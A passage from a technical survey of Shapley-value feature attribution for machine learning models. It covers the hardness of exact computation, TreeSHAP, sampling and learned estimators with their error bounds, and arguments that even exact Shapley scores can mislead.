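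2. Because the features are independent, this only changes their probabilities. A feature that usually has its actual value with probability p now has it with probability (p + z)/(1 + z). One average output therefore covers all the random coalitions at once.
3. Compute that average with feature i present and again with it absent. The difference is the average gain.
4. A particular coalition of size k comes up with probability z^k/(1 + z)^(n − 1). If G(k) is the total gain over all coalitions of size k, then

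(1 + z)^(n − 1) × average gain = G(0) + G(1)z + … + G(n − 1)z^(n − 1)

5. Repeat with n different values of z. This gives n equations in n unknowns, which always have exactly one solution.

For the conference paper, four values of z are enough.

| z | Probability that each other feature has its actual value | Average gain from a new framework | Average gain × (1 + z)³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
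| 1 | 3/4 | 0.422 | 3.375 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 0.579 | 15.625 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 0.670 | 42.875 |

Solving the equations gives totals of 1/8, 3/4, 3/2 and 1. The Shapley weights for coalitions of size 0 to 3 are 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4. The feature is present half the time when it is unknown, so learning that it is present brings only half the gain. The Shapley value is therefore ½ × (1/32 + 1/16 + 1/8 + 1/4) = 15/64.

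The other values are 23/64 for following the guidelines, 15/64 for nice applications and −9/64 for the missing deep result. All four sum to 44/64. Subtracting that from the prediction of 1 leaves 5/16, the conference's average acceptance rate, as the first direction requires.

### Which models have easy averages

With independent features, the average output of a linear regression is its output at the features' means. A decision tree sends each input to one leaf, so its average is the sum of each leaf's value times the probability of reaching it. The average output of an ensemble that adds up many trees is the sum of the trees' averages. Computing exact Shapley values for all these models therefore takes polynomial time.

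Logistic regression passes a weighted sum of the features through the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with outputs between 0 and 1. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that the model's average output is #P-hard to compute, even if every feature is a fair coin flip.

The proof uses the problem of counting the ways to split a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. For the list 1, 2, 3, each feature decides whether one number goes into the first group. The weights are so large that the sigmoid outputs almost exactly 1 if that group's sum is more than 3, half the total, and almost exactly 0 otherwise. An unequal split has exactly one group with more than half the total, while an equal split has none. Three of the eight possible first groups sum to more than 3, so the average output is about 3/8. If every split were unequal, it would be about 4/8, and the missing 1/8 comes from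 the one equal split, {3} and {1, 2}. Computing such averages is therefore at least as hard as counting equal splits, which is #P-hard.

Networks of sigmoid units include logistic regression as a special case, so computing their exact Shapley values is also #P-hard. But the proof needs numbers with many digits. When the weights in a logistic regression have only a few digits, a table of running totals gives the average output quickly. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) calls this running time pseudo-polynomial. Analysts can also explain the log-odds of a logistic regression, which is easy because the log-odds are the weighted sum before the sigmoid and therefore linear.

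When features depend on one another, conditional Shapley values can be hard to compute even if the model's average output is easy to compute. In a naive Bayes distribution, one feature influences all the others, which are otherwise unrelated. Suppose the model returns that one feature. Its average output is trivial to compute, but Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that deciding whether the feature's conditional Shapley value exceeds a threshold is NP-hard. Each known feature adds evidence about the first one, and the resulting probability is a sigmoid of the total evidence, so the hardness again follows from the number-splitting problem. If the distribution is a dataset, computing conditional Shapley values is #P-hard, even though averaging the model's output takes one pass through the data.

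Asymmetric Shapley values can avoid this difficulty by putting the common cause first. But Companeetz and colleagues proved that this works only for models whose Shapley values are already easy to compute when features are independent, so exact computation remains hard for logistic regression.

### Circuits

Arenas and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm for computing exact Shapley values on certain circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, assuming independent features. The circuits must be "decomposable", meaning that the inputs to an AND gate share no features, and "deterministic", meaning that the inputs to an OR gate are never true together. Decision trees convert easily into such circuits, and a circuit of this kind can be exponentially smaller than any decision tree for the same function.

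The algorithm gives each gate a list of totals, one for each coalition size, and works up from the features:

- For a single feature, the list contains its average and its actual value. For "nice applications" that is (1/2, 1).
- A NOT gate subtracts each total from the number of coalitions of that size.
- An OR gate adds its inputs' lists, after an adjustment if they use different features.
- An AND gate multiplies its inputs' lists as if they were polynomials. For "new framework and nice applications", (1/2 + z)(1/2 + z) = 1/4 + z + z², so the list is (1/4, 1, 1).

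To score a feature, the algorithm computes these lists with the feature present and again with it absent. The running time is proportional to the size of the circuit times n², and the algorithm doesn't need to solve any equations.

If either condition is dropped, the problem becomes #P-hard. For example, "a deep result, or a new framework and nice applications" breaks the second condition because a paper can have all three, which makes both sides of the OR true. The solutions of this small formula are easy to count, but counting the solutions of such formulas is #P-hard in general.

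Approximation can also be hard. For formulas of this kind, Arenas and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time sampling scheme can always get within, say, 10% of the true Shapley value. They also proved that no polynomial-time method, even a randomized one, can reliably tell which of two features has the higher value. Both results rest on widely believed assumptions, and neither contradicts Štrumbelj and Kononenko's guarantee for sampling, which limits absolute error rather than relative error. For example, an estimate of zero for a true value of 0.001 has an absolute error of only 0.001 but a relative error of 100%.

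### Why TreeSHAP is fast

Lundberg, Erion and Lee introduced TreeSHAP, now the standard method for tree ensembles, in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018). For a tree with L leaves, M features and a maximum depth of D, going through every coalition takes time proportional to L × M × 2^M, while TreeSHAP takes time proportional to L × D². With 64 leaves, 20 features and a depth of 6, the product is about 1.3 billion for going through every coalition and 2,304 for TreeSHAP.

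The method treats a tree's output as a sum over leaves, each contributing its value if the input reaches it and nothing otherwise. Shapley values are linear, so they can be computed separately for each leaf and added. An input reaches a leaf only if it passes every test on the path, so a leaf works like an AND gate on at most D features, and the total for each coalition size again comes from multiplying polynomials. Leaves that share part of a path also share that part of the calculation. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduced the time further, to L × D.

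The original TreeSHAP handles an unknown feature by following both branches and weighting them by their shares of the training data. This was meant to give conditional values, but it doesn't. In the seaside town, half the days fall in summer, and 80% of summer days and 20% of winter days are warm. Suppose a tree tests season before temperature and outputs 1 on warm summer days and 0 otherwise, and we want to explain its output for a warm summer day.

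| Known features | Original TreeSHAP | Conditional v(S) | Marginal v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| season | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| temperature | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The conditional and marginal Shapley values are both 0.3 for each feature. TreeSHAP gives season 0.45 and temperature 0.15. If the tree tested temperature first, the two scores would swap, although the function would be the same.

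Van den Broeck and colleagues gave a similar counterexample. They also showed that no polynomial-time repair can produce the true conditional values unless P = NP, because a tree can store a whole dataset and computing conditional values for datasets is #P-hard.

A later version, Interventional TreeSHAP, computes baseline and marginal values instead, and Chen and colleagues confirm that it is exact. The algorithm compares the input with one reference input at a time. Suppose that *a* features on the path to a leaf pass their tests only with their actual values, and *b* features pass only with their reference values. A coalition reaches the leaf if it contains all of the first group and none of the second. Each feature in the first group gets the leaf's value times (*a* − 1)! *b*!/(*a* + *b*)!, and each feature in the second gets minus the leaf's value times *a*! (*b* − 1)!/(*a* + *b*)!. Averaging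 over reference inputs gives the marginal values, in time proportional to the size of the tree and the number of references.

### How the variant changes the difficulty

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows the same gap between variants in more settings. It allows features to follow a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes from one feature to the next and influences each one. Independent features and datasets are special cases. For linear regression, decision trees and ensembles that add up their trees, baseline and marginal values can still be computed in polynomial time, but conditional values are hard to compute. This is a practical reason to use marginal values where either kind would do.

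Even baseline Shapley values are hard to compute exactly for tree ensembles that take a majority vote. The proof turns a logic formula with m clauses into an ensemble, with one extra feature that acts as a switch. One tree per clause votes yes if its clause is true and the switch is on, and another m − 1 trees always vote no. A majority of the 2m − 1 votes is m, so the ensemble outputs 1 only if every clause is true and the switch is on. Every feature is set to 1 in the input to explain and 0 in the reference, so each coalition corresponds to one setting of the formula's variables. The switch then has a positive Shapley value exactly when some setting makes the formula true, which is NP-hard to decide.

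A regression ensemble avoids this because its output is a sum of its trees' outputs, and Shapley values are linear, so they can be computed for each tree separately and then added. *Additive Models Explained* reports the same contrast for models that sum a separate function of each feature, where exact computation takes polynomial time for regression but is hard for classification.

For sigmoid networks, the proof uses a weighted vote like the parliament in Serrano's example. It is hard to determine whether a small party can ever change the result, and a sigmoid network can imitate the vote so closely that we can tell from the party's Shapley value. Two rectifiers can also imitate the vote. If the party sizes are whole numbers and the coalition's total is s, then max(0, s − q + 1) − max(0, s − q) is 1 when s reaches the quota q and 0 otherwise. Therefore, unless P = NP, fast methods such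 as DASP can't be made exact for every network and still run in polynomial time, even with a fixed baseline.

The table combines these results. "Hard" means no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. The marginal column covers both independent features and datasets.

| Model | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional, independent features | Conditional, dependent features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
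| Linear or additive regression | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | hard |
| Decision tree | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | hard |
| Tree ensemble, outputs added | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | hard |
| Deterministic, decomposable circuit | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | hard |
| Tree ensemble, majority vote | hard | hard | hard | hard |
| Logistic regression, sigmoid network | hard | hard | hard | hard |

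### Narrow networks and deep ones

In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) studied which properties make Shapley values easier to compute for some neural networks than for others, using marginal values. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, and a tensor network stores a large tensor as many small ones linked together. Computing Shapley values for tensor networks in general is #P-hard. If the small tensors form a chain, called a tensor train, the computation takes polynomial time and divides well among parallel processors. Decision trees, linear models and tree ensembles that sum their trees' outputs can be converted into tensor trains.

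Binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal values are all −1 or +1, can also be converted to tensor trains, although the resulting train may be enormous. Each unit in such a network checks whether the number of inputs that match the signs of their weights reaches a threshold. The conversion takes time proportional to R^W times a polynomial in the depth and the number of inputs, where W is the number of units in the widest layer and R is the largest threshold in the network. To see where R^W comes from, suppose we read the inputs one by one and keep a running count for each unit in the first layer. Each count can stop at R, so W units have about R^W combinations of counts.

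This leads to different results for depth, width and sparsity, which the paper measures by R:

- Fixing the depth doesn't help. A single hidden layer can have one unit for each clause of a logic formula, and the output unit can check that all the clauses are true, so the problem remains NP-hard.
- Fixing the width gives polynomial time. R can't usefully exceed the number of inputs to a unit, so R^W is at most a fixed power of the network's size, but that power grows with the width.
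- Fixing both the width and R turns R^W into a constant. The remaining time is polynomial, and its exponent no longer depends on the width.

With R = 10, the factor is a manageable 100,000 for a network 5 units wide and 10^50 for one 50 units wide.

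## 2021 to 2026: estimators with known error

Computing Shapley values exactly is hard for most neural networks, so analysts usually estimate them from a sample of coalitions. KernelSHAP, the most popular way to do this, originally came with no error bars and no guidance on how many coalitions to sample. Covert and Lee added both in *Improving KernelSHAP*.

### Bias and variance in KernelSHAP

The solution to KernelSHAP's regression depends on two sets of averages, one describing how often each pair of features appears together in a coalition and the other describing the values of the coalitions that contain each feature. KernelSHAP estimates both from the same sample. The first set does not depend on the model, so Covert and Lee calculated it exactly and estimated only the second, which produced a provably unbiased version.

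Unbiased KernelSHAP is also much less accurate than the original for the same number of samples. An additive model, where v(S) is the baseline plus a fixed score for each feature in S, shows why. The original recovers these scores exactly once it has sampled enough different coalitions, even if one feature happens to appear too often. In the unbiased version, that imbalance affects only one set of averages, so the error no longer cancels. When Covert and Lee ran both versions 250 times on a prediction from census data, nearly all of the error was variance, so they recommend the original.

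### Why pairing coalitions cancels error

Their main improvement was to pair every sampled coalition with its complement, which contains all the other features. Suppose a model has three features and a baseline of 0. Features 1 and 2 add 10 to the prediction only when both are present, and feature 3 has no effect. The Shapley values are 5, 5 and 0.

If KernelSHAP samples only {1} and {2}, both have value 0, so features 1 and 2 get scores of 0. The scores must sum to 10, so feature 3 gets a score of 10 even though it has no effect. The complements {2, 3} and {1, 3} also have value 0, and by themselves they would give scores of 10, 10 and −10. A regression on all four coalitions gives the correct scores of 5, 5 and 0. Four coalitions not chosen in complementary pairs can do worse. For example, {1}, {2}, {3} and {1, 3} give scores of 2, 6 and 2.

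In general, the best fit to a pair makes the scores of the features in S sum to

½ × [v(N) − v(∅) + v(S) − v(N without S)]

For the interaction worth 10, this is 10 if S contains both features, 5 if it contains one and 0 if it contains neither. These are the correct Shapley shares, so pairing removes all the error caused by interactions between two features, but larger interactions can still cause errors. In the three-feature network from the first section, the pair {1} and {2, 3} gives feature 1 a score of ½(1 + 2 − 0) = 1.5, but the exact value is 1.333.

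This table shows how many samples each version needed to reach the same accuracy, relative to the fastest version, over 100 predictions per dataset.

| Version | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |
| Unbiased, paired | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
| Original | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| Original, paired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

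Covert and Lee's theorem about pairing applies only to the unbiased version and requires a condition on v that some models do not meet. *Shapley Values* (2025) later proved that pairing also benefits the original version and showed that this version's errors follow a normal distribution for large samples.

### Knowing when to stop

The variance of the unbiased version is inversely proportional to the number of samples, and the program can estimate it as it runs. The original version has no such formula, but its variance fell at the same rate in experiments. Covert and Lee therefore estimate the original version's variance by solving the regression separately on several small batches, measuring the variance of the scores across batches, and scaling it down to match the full sample size.

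The standard errors give each score a confidence interval. They also provide a stopping rule, which ends sampling when the largest standard error is below a chosen share, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If the largest standard error is still 3% of the gap after 2,000 samples, cutting it to a third takes nine times as many samples, or 18,000 in total. In the experiments, these forecasts of the total number of samples were somewhat too high at first and became more accurate as sampling continued.

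### Leverage SHAP: choosing which coalitions to sample

KernelSHAP samples each coalition with probability proportional to its regression weight, which is reasonable but came with no guarantee of accuracy for a given number of samples. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) instead sets these probabilities by leverage, a standard measure of how much one observation influences a regression. A coalition's leverage is the change in its fitted value when its observed value rises by 1.

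The Shapley formula is enough to calculate it. Let S have s members, and let C(n, s) again be the number of coalitions of that size. Raising v(S) by 1 raises the Shapley value of each member of S by

(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n! = 1 / [s × C(n, s)]

The fitted value of S is the baseline plus the scores of its s members. It therefore rises by s times this amount, so

leverage of S = 1 / C(n, s)

Each of the C(n, s) coalitions of size s has leverage 1/C(n, s), so the total leverage of each size is 1. Sampling by leverage therefore means picking a size from 1 to n − 1 uniformly at random, then picking a random coalition of that size. With 100 features, KernelSHAP would use about 20% of its samples on coalitions with one feature present or one missing, compared with 2% for Leverage SHAP. Leverage SHAP also pairs coalitions, avoids sampling the same one twice, and reweights the sample so that the regression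 still estimates the Shapley values.

The theorem involves an error level ε and a failure probability δ. With a number of evaluations proportional to

n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ)

the regression error of the estimated scores is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than 1 + ε times that of the exact Shapley values. For fixed ε and δ, this grows roughly as n log n. An image with 784 pixels gives n log n ≈ 5,200, before a constant factor that the theorem leaves unspecified.

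A bound on regression error is not yet a bound on the scores. Musco and Witter derive one:

sum of squared errors in the scores ≤ ε × γ × sum of squared Shapley values

The numerator of γ is the weighted squared error when the exact Shapley values are used to predict every v(S). The denominator is the weighted squared difference between those predictions and the ones that would result if every feature had the same score. γ is 0 for an additive model and 0.38 for the three-feature network. It becomes large when interactions between features outweigh their separate effects, or when the scores are nearly equal.

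Calculating γ requires evaluating every coalition, so analysts cannot check it for models with many features. On four datasets with 4 to 12 features, the median γ ranged from 0.14 to 0.40. Musco and Witter also constructed value functions with larger γ, and the errors of all the regression methods they tested grew with γ.

Their main experiments were on tree ensembles, for which TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values. The table gives the average squared error with 10n evaluations, as a fraction of the sum of squared Shapley values.

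| Method | California housing | Census income | Communities and crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.0300 | 0.0596 | 0.1180 |
| KernelSHAP, paired | 0.0007 | 0.0064 | 0.0257 |
| KernelSHAP in the SHAP software | 0.0030 | 0.0104 | 0.0231 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.0002 | 0.0042 | 0.0139 |

Across datasets and budgets from 5n to 160n, excluding cases where the budget covered every coalition, Leverage SHAP had half the squared error of the SHAP software's version of KernelSHAP. Its scores were therefore typically about 29% closer to the exact ones. Most of the improvement over basic KernelSHAP comes from pairing, which the SHAP software also uses. Musco and Witter say that later work by Tyler Chen and colleagues established guarantees for KernelSHAP too.

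### Fitting a model and correcting it

Leverage SHAP is most accurate when v is nearly additive. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, allow a more flexible approximation. By linearity, for any function f of the coalitions,

φ(v) = φ(f) + φ(v − f)

Their method, Regression MSR, fits f to a sample of coalition values. If f is an ensemble of decision trees, a fast algorithm gives its exact Shapley values. Sampling is then needed only for the remainder, v − f. For feature i, each sampled coalition S contributes

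[v(S) − f(S)] × weight / (probability of sampling S)

where the weight is (s − 1)!(n − s)!/n! if S contains i, and −s!(n − s − 1)!/n! if it does not. One coalition therefore helps to estimate every score. Earlier estimators used this formula without f, and their variance depended on the size of v(S) itself. Here it depends only on how far f is from v.

For the three-feature network, suppose f gives the correct value for every coalition except {1, 2}, where it gives 2.4 instead of 3. The Shapley values of f are 1.233, 0.733 and −0.967. If the sampler draws the six intermediate coalitions with equal probability, it draws {1, 2} one time in six on average. That draw contributes 0.6 × (1/6)/(1/6) = 0.6 to the correction for feature 1, and the other draws contribute nothing, so the correction averages 0.1. The corrections for features 2 and 3 average 0.1 and −0.2. Adding these averages to the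 Shapley values of f gives the exact values.

The correction would be biased if it used the same coalitions that f was fitted on, because f is closest to v on those coalitions. Witter and colleagues therefore divide the sample into ten parts and fit ten versions of f, each on nine parts. They correct each version with the part left out of its fit, then average the results.

On eight datasets with 40n evaluations, Tree MSR, the version with tree ensembles, had an average relative squared error of 0.000135. Leverage SHAP's error was 3.4 times as high, KernelSHAP's 6.5 times and permutation sampling's 11 times. For datasets with at least 30 features, the model to explain was a random forest, which is easier for another tree ensemble to approximate. But on a neural network trained on the 12-feature census data, Tree MSR's error was still only about 1/31 of Leverage SHAP's. With fewer evaluations,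 the trees have too little data to learn from, and the advantage disappears.

The theorem for this method guarantees a squared error of at most ε times a weighted sum of the squared differences between v and f. With ten parts, this guarantee requires 10,000n evaluations for ε = 0.1 and a 10% chance of failure. The evidence for using only 40n evaluations therefore comes from the experiments.

### Training a network to produce the scores

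All these methods start again for each prediction. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trained a second network, the explainer, to output all the scores in one pass. It needs no exact Shapley values to learn from. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw an input and a coalition S, using KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities.
2. Run the explainer on the input to get a score for each feature.
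3. Split any difference between the sum of the scores and v(N) − v(∅) equally among the features.
4. Calculate the squared difference between v(S) − v(∅) and the sum of the scores in S.
5. Adjust the explainer to reduce that error.

The explainer is trained on KernelSHAP's regression, averaged over many inputs. For each input, the Shapley values minimize the expected error, so a perfectly trained explainer would output them exactly.

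On census, news and bankruptcy data, with 12 to 96 features, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 evaluations per prediction to match FastSHAP's accuracy. Paired KernelSHAP needed 250 to 1,000, and the best permutation method 200 to 500.

For images, Jethani and colleagues divided each picture into 196 squares and explained a ResNet-50, a common image classifier.

| Minutes | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
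| Training FastSHAP | 694 | 146 |
| Explaining 1,000 images with FastSHAP | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Explaining 1,000 images with KernelSHAP | 454 | 1,090 |

At these rates, FastSHAP saves time after about 1,530 images on CIFAR-10 and 135 on Imagenette. No exact values were available for the images, so the test removed squares in order of importance and measured how quickly the classifier's original answers changed. FastSHAP did best, but a version of KernelSHAP with the same v(S) did better than FastSHAP when the test instead added the most important squares first. FastSHAP skipped the adjustment in step 3 for images, so its scores may not sum correctly.

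Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, extended the approach to networks that split an image into 196 patches and combine information across them using a mechanism called attention. They remove a patch by blocking attention to it, without replacement pixels. Most models have not learned to handle missing patches, so Covert, Kim and Lee first train a surrogate network to estimate v(S), as Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues did. The trained explainer needs one pass, whereas KernelSHAP needed more than 100,000 samples to converge on these models.

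Covert and colleagues also prove a bound for n patches:

average error ≤ √[2H × (training loss − loss of the exact Shapley values)]

Here H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1), which is about 5.9 for 196 patches. The bound shows that reducing the loss brings the scores closer to the Shapley values. It is harder to use as an error bar, because analysts rarely know what loss the exact values would have. It also applies only to the average error over all images, so the explainer could still be badly wrong about an unusual one.

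### Language models

For a language model, the features may be the words or sentences of a prompt, and each evaluation runs the model on the prompt with some of them masked. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) fits boosted decision trees to the outputs and extracts the most important interactions. The method relies on the fact that when a large group of features interacts strongly in a language model, smaller groups within it usually do too. Trees can therefore find the large group by building on the smaller ones.

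ProxySPEX needed a tenth as many model runs as SPEX, an earlier method for finding interactions. On four datasets, it reconstructed the model's outputs 20% more faithfully than methods that give each feature a single score. Part of that advantage comes from allowing interactions in the reconstruction, so the result does not show that ProxySPEX estimates Shapley values more accurately. Witter and colleagues report that ProxySPEX estimates them better than KernelSHAP with up to about 5n model runs, but worse with moderate or larger budgets. For a 500-word prompt, 5n is 2,500 runs of the language model, while the 40n used to test Tree MSR is 20,000.

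### Comparing cost and guarantees

| Method | Model evaluations per explanation | Guarantee | Access to the model | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | any budget | unbiased, with error bars | outputs | none |
| Unbiased KernelSHAP | set by the stopping rule, often very many | unbiased, with error bars | outputs | none |
| Paired KernelSHAP | set by the stopping rule | converges to the exact values, with approximate error bars | outputs | none |
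| Leverage SHAP | order n log n for the theorem, 5n to 160n in tests | error bound that depends on γ | outputs | none |
| Tree MSR | 10n to 640n in tests | unbiased, with a bound that depends on the fit | outputs | small tree models for each explanation |
| FastSHAP | one pass through the explainer | exact only if training is perfect | outputs | hours, once per model |
| FastSHAP for vision transformers | one pass through the explainer | bound on the average error | ability to block attention | a surrogate and an explainer, once per model |
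| ProxySPEX | best suited to about 5n or fewer | none | outputs | tree models for each explanation |

For a few important predictions, paired KernelSHAP or Leverage SHAP is a sensible default, and Tree MSR is worth trying when the budget reaches about 40n. FastSHAP makes more sense for thousands of predictions from the same model. DASP needs the network's weights and has no error bound. Boetius and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly tested estimators on tiny networks or on models whose exact values are easy to compute, such as trees. They provide exact values for larger networks as a harder test.

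### Errors in v(S) itself

These guarantees cover only the error from sampling coalitions. If the analyst uses an estimate u(S) in place of the true v(S), more sampling brings the scores closer to the Shapley values of u. By linearity, these differ from the Shapley values of v by φ(u − v), and more sampling does not reduce that error.

In the bike-rental example, the expected temperature in a given season was 0.5 x1, which made the conditional value of season alone 10. If the analyst fits a slope of 0.8 instead, the estimate for season alone becomes 16, and the attributions become 8 for season and 22 for temperature, rather than 5 and 25. Both scores are off by 3, even though the program evaluated all four coalitions and so has no sampling error.

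Marginal values average over replacement inputs, so estimating them from a few replacements adds random noise. A fixed baseline avoids this noise because v(S) takes only one model run. For marginal values, more sampling can remove the noise if the program draws new replacements for each coalition. Covert and Lee show that the regression converges even with one random draw per coalition. They used this to measure feature importance across whole datasets, where averaging over all the data for each coalition was too slow to finish.

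Conditional and causal values depend on a distribution the analyst must learn, and errors in that distribution do not average out. Aas and colleagues' simulations showed that these errors can be large. Most tests of the newer estimators do not measure them. For example, FastSHAP by default estimates conditional values with a surrogate network, and the reference values in its main accuracy tests came from the same surrogate.

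*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* uses a causal graph to avoid evaluating interventions that must have the same effect. If one feature in a coalition blocks every path from a second feature to the outcome, also setting the second feature changes nothing. With the same budget, the paper's estimators can have errors several orders of magnitude smaller than those of Leverage SHAP and Regression MSR. But all these estimators take v(S) from the same learned causal model, so a wrong arrow in the graph affects every method and the reference values.

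If a hidden common cause links two features and the analyst treats the link as a direct effect, the confidence interval from sampling can shrink to almost nothing around the wrong score. The interval cannot reveal this error, but repeating the calculation with other plausible causal graphs can.

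## 2020 to 2026: arguments that even exact Shapley values can mislead

Several groups have argued that Shapley values do not support the conclusions people usually draw from them, even when an analyst knows v(S) exactly and evaluates every coalition.

### What the axioms mean for a model

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* questions the linearity axiom, which game theorists had also found hard to defend. Kumar and colleagues accept that the axiom suits linear models with independent features. Without it, an attribution rule could give the same score to every feature that has any effect.

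They argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative for models that multiply their features. Suppose f = x1 × x2, the features are independent with mean 0, and the input is x1 = 10 and x2 = 0.5. The prediction is 5. If either feature is unknown, the expected output is 0, so each feature gets a Shapley value of 2.5. Yet raising x1 by 1 would add 0.5 to the output, while raising x2 by 1 would add 10.

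The equal scores make sense as an explanation of why the output is 5 instead of 0, because replacing either feature with its mean would return the output to 0. But they don't show how a small change in a feature would affect the output.

Another of their examples is a model with a single feature, f = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A person with x = 1 has a prediction of 2, and the average output is 0, so the Shapley value of x is 2. The output is already at its maximum, although a positive score for an above-average value might suggest that raising x further would increase it.

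Shapley values also depend on which features the analyst includes. In the earlier coin-flip example, where the model outputs 1 only if A and B are both 1, each had a conditional value of 3/8. If the analyst adds C, an exact copy of B, and averages over every order, A rises to 5/12 while B and C get 1/6 each. Two fairness audits of the same predictions could therefore give a sensitive feature different scores because only one included a stand-in for it. Treating B and C as one feature, as Olsen did with temperature and perceived temperature, restores the original scores.

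*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related limit on feature rankings, with each step checked by computer in the language Lean. Suppose two features are correlated, and two equally accurate models each rely on a different one. A ranking that is faithful to each model puts the features in opposite orders, so it is not stable. A ranking that stays the same for both models must either be wrong about one of them or leave the pair unranked.

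### Compared with what?

Kumar and colleagues cite Tim Miller's review of the social-science literature, which, like norm theory, holds that people explain events by contrasting them with alternatives. Shapley values contrast a prediction with the average prediction, but that average may not match any actual case and may not be what anyone expected.

In 2019 Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly had proposed letting the analyst choose a reference group. Each score then helps explain why this prediction differs from the model's predictions for that group. In the bike-rental example, the model adds 10 rentals per degree, and the day is 3 degrees above the annual mean. Compared with all days, temperature gets a score of +30. Compared with midsummer days that average 5 degrees above the annual mean, it gets −20. Both scores are correct, and stating the reference group removes the apparent conflict.

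This answers the objection about averages but not the one about action. Kumar and colleagues point out that changing one input to its reference value is only one of many changes a Shapley value averages. In the three-feature network, feature 1 has a score of 1.333, but setting it to zero lowers the output by only 1.

They also doubt that people want credit split among all the causes. In their example, a beetle grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. According to the philosopher Peter Lipton, people prefer to cite the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. If a beetle has both mutations and absent features are set to 0, the Shapley values are 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. This ranks temperature first, as Lipton would, but a third of the credit still goes to the mutations.

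### When scores are no better than a coin flip

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) turned the objection about action into a theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. The theorem covers any method that satisfies efficiency and a limited form of linearity, which requires that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

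Marginal Shapley values, baseline Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Conditional Shapley values fail the linearity requirement when features are correlated, because they can be nonzero for a feature the model does not use.

Choose an input, a feature and a small range around that feature's actual value. Then choose two ways the output might respond within that range, such as rising or falling as the feature increases. A user who sees only the attributions has to say which is true. Specificity is the user's chance of recognizing the first behavior, and sensitivity is the chance of recognizing the second, each for the least favorable model with that behavior. The theorem is

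specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

for every possible way of reading the scores. Flipping a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1.

The theorem assumes that the reference data sometimes put the feature outside the chosen range. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes ones that follow either behavior inside the range and continue piecewise linearly outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second assumption.

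The proof uses models that depend on only one feature. Linearity and efficiency then require that feature's score to equal the prediction minus the average output. The average depends partly on the model's outputs outside the range, so changing those outputs can produce any score.

For example, suppose x is uniform between 0 and 10, and we want to explain the prediction at x = 5. Model A outputs x − 5 up to x = 6, then falls linearly from 1 at x = 6 to 0 at x = 10. Its average output is −1 and its prediction is 0, so x gets a score of 1. Model B is A's mirror image around x = 5. It has the same average, prediction and score, but its output falls between 4 and 6, where A's rises. Model C outputs x − 5 everywhere, so it matches A between 4 and 6, but its score is 0.

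Bilodeau and colleagues apply this to a 2021 study of cancer trials. The study took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results, which doesn't follow from the scores alone.

A worst-case theorem does not show how often the problem arises. For a simple family of models, f = axⁿ − x with the coefficient a drawn at random, the sign of the score provably disagrees with the sign of the slope at x = 1 for between a quarter and half of the models, under a mild condition on the reference data.

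They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and explained 20 inputs per network. One task was to tell whether raising or lowering a feature, by up to 10% of its range, would give the higher output. The other was to tell whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance. The image results are weaker evidence about exact Shapley values, because the software approximated them by hiding groups of pixels.

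The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, for which the scores do reveal the response. It also doesn't apply to the task Shapley values were defined for, dividing up the difference between a prediction and a reference. For a small enough change in the inputs, the gradient correctly describes the response. For larger changes, an analyst can run the model on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether changing ten watermark pixels by 5% moves the output by more than 1%. The test detects over 90% of sensitive models without false alarms, provided the output cannot change faster than the inputs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method works best for a specific question about a few of them.

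### A relevant feature with a score of zero

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva compared Shapley values with a logic-based definition of feature relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if no feature can be removed without losing that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

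Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, give a small example in which all four inputs are equally likely:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

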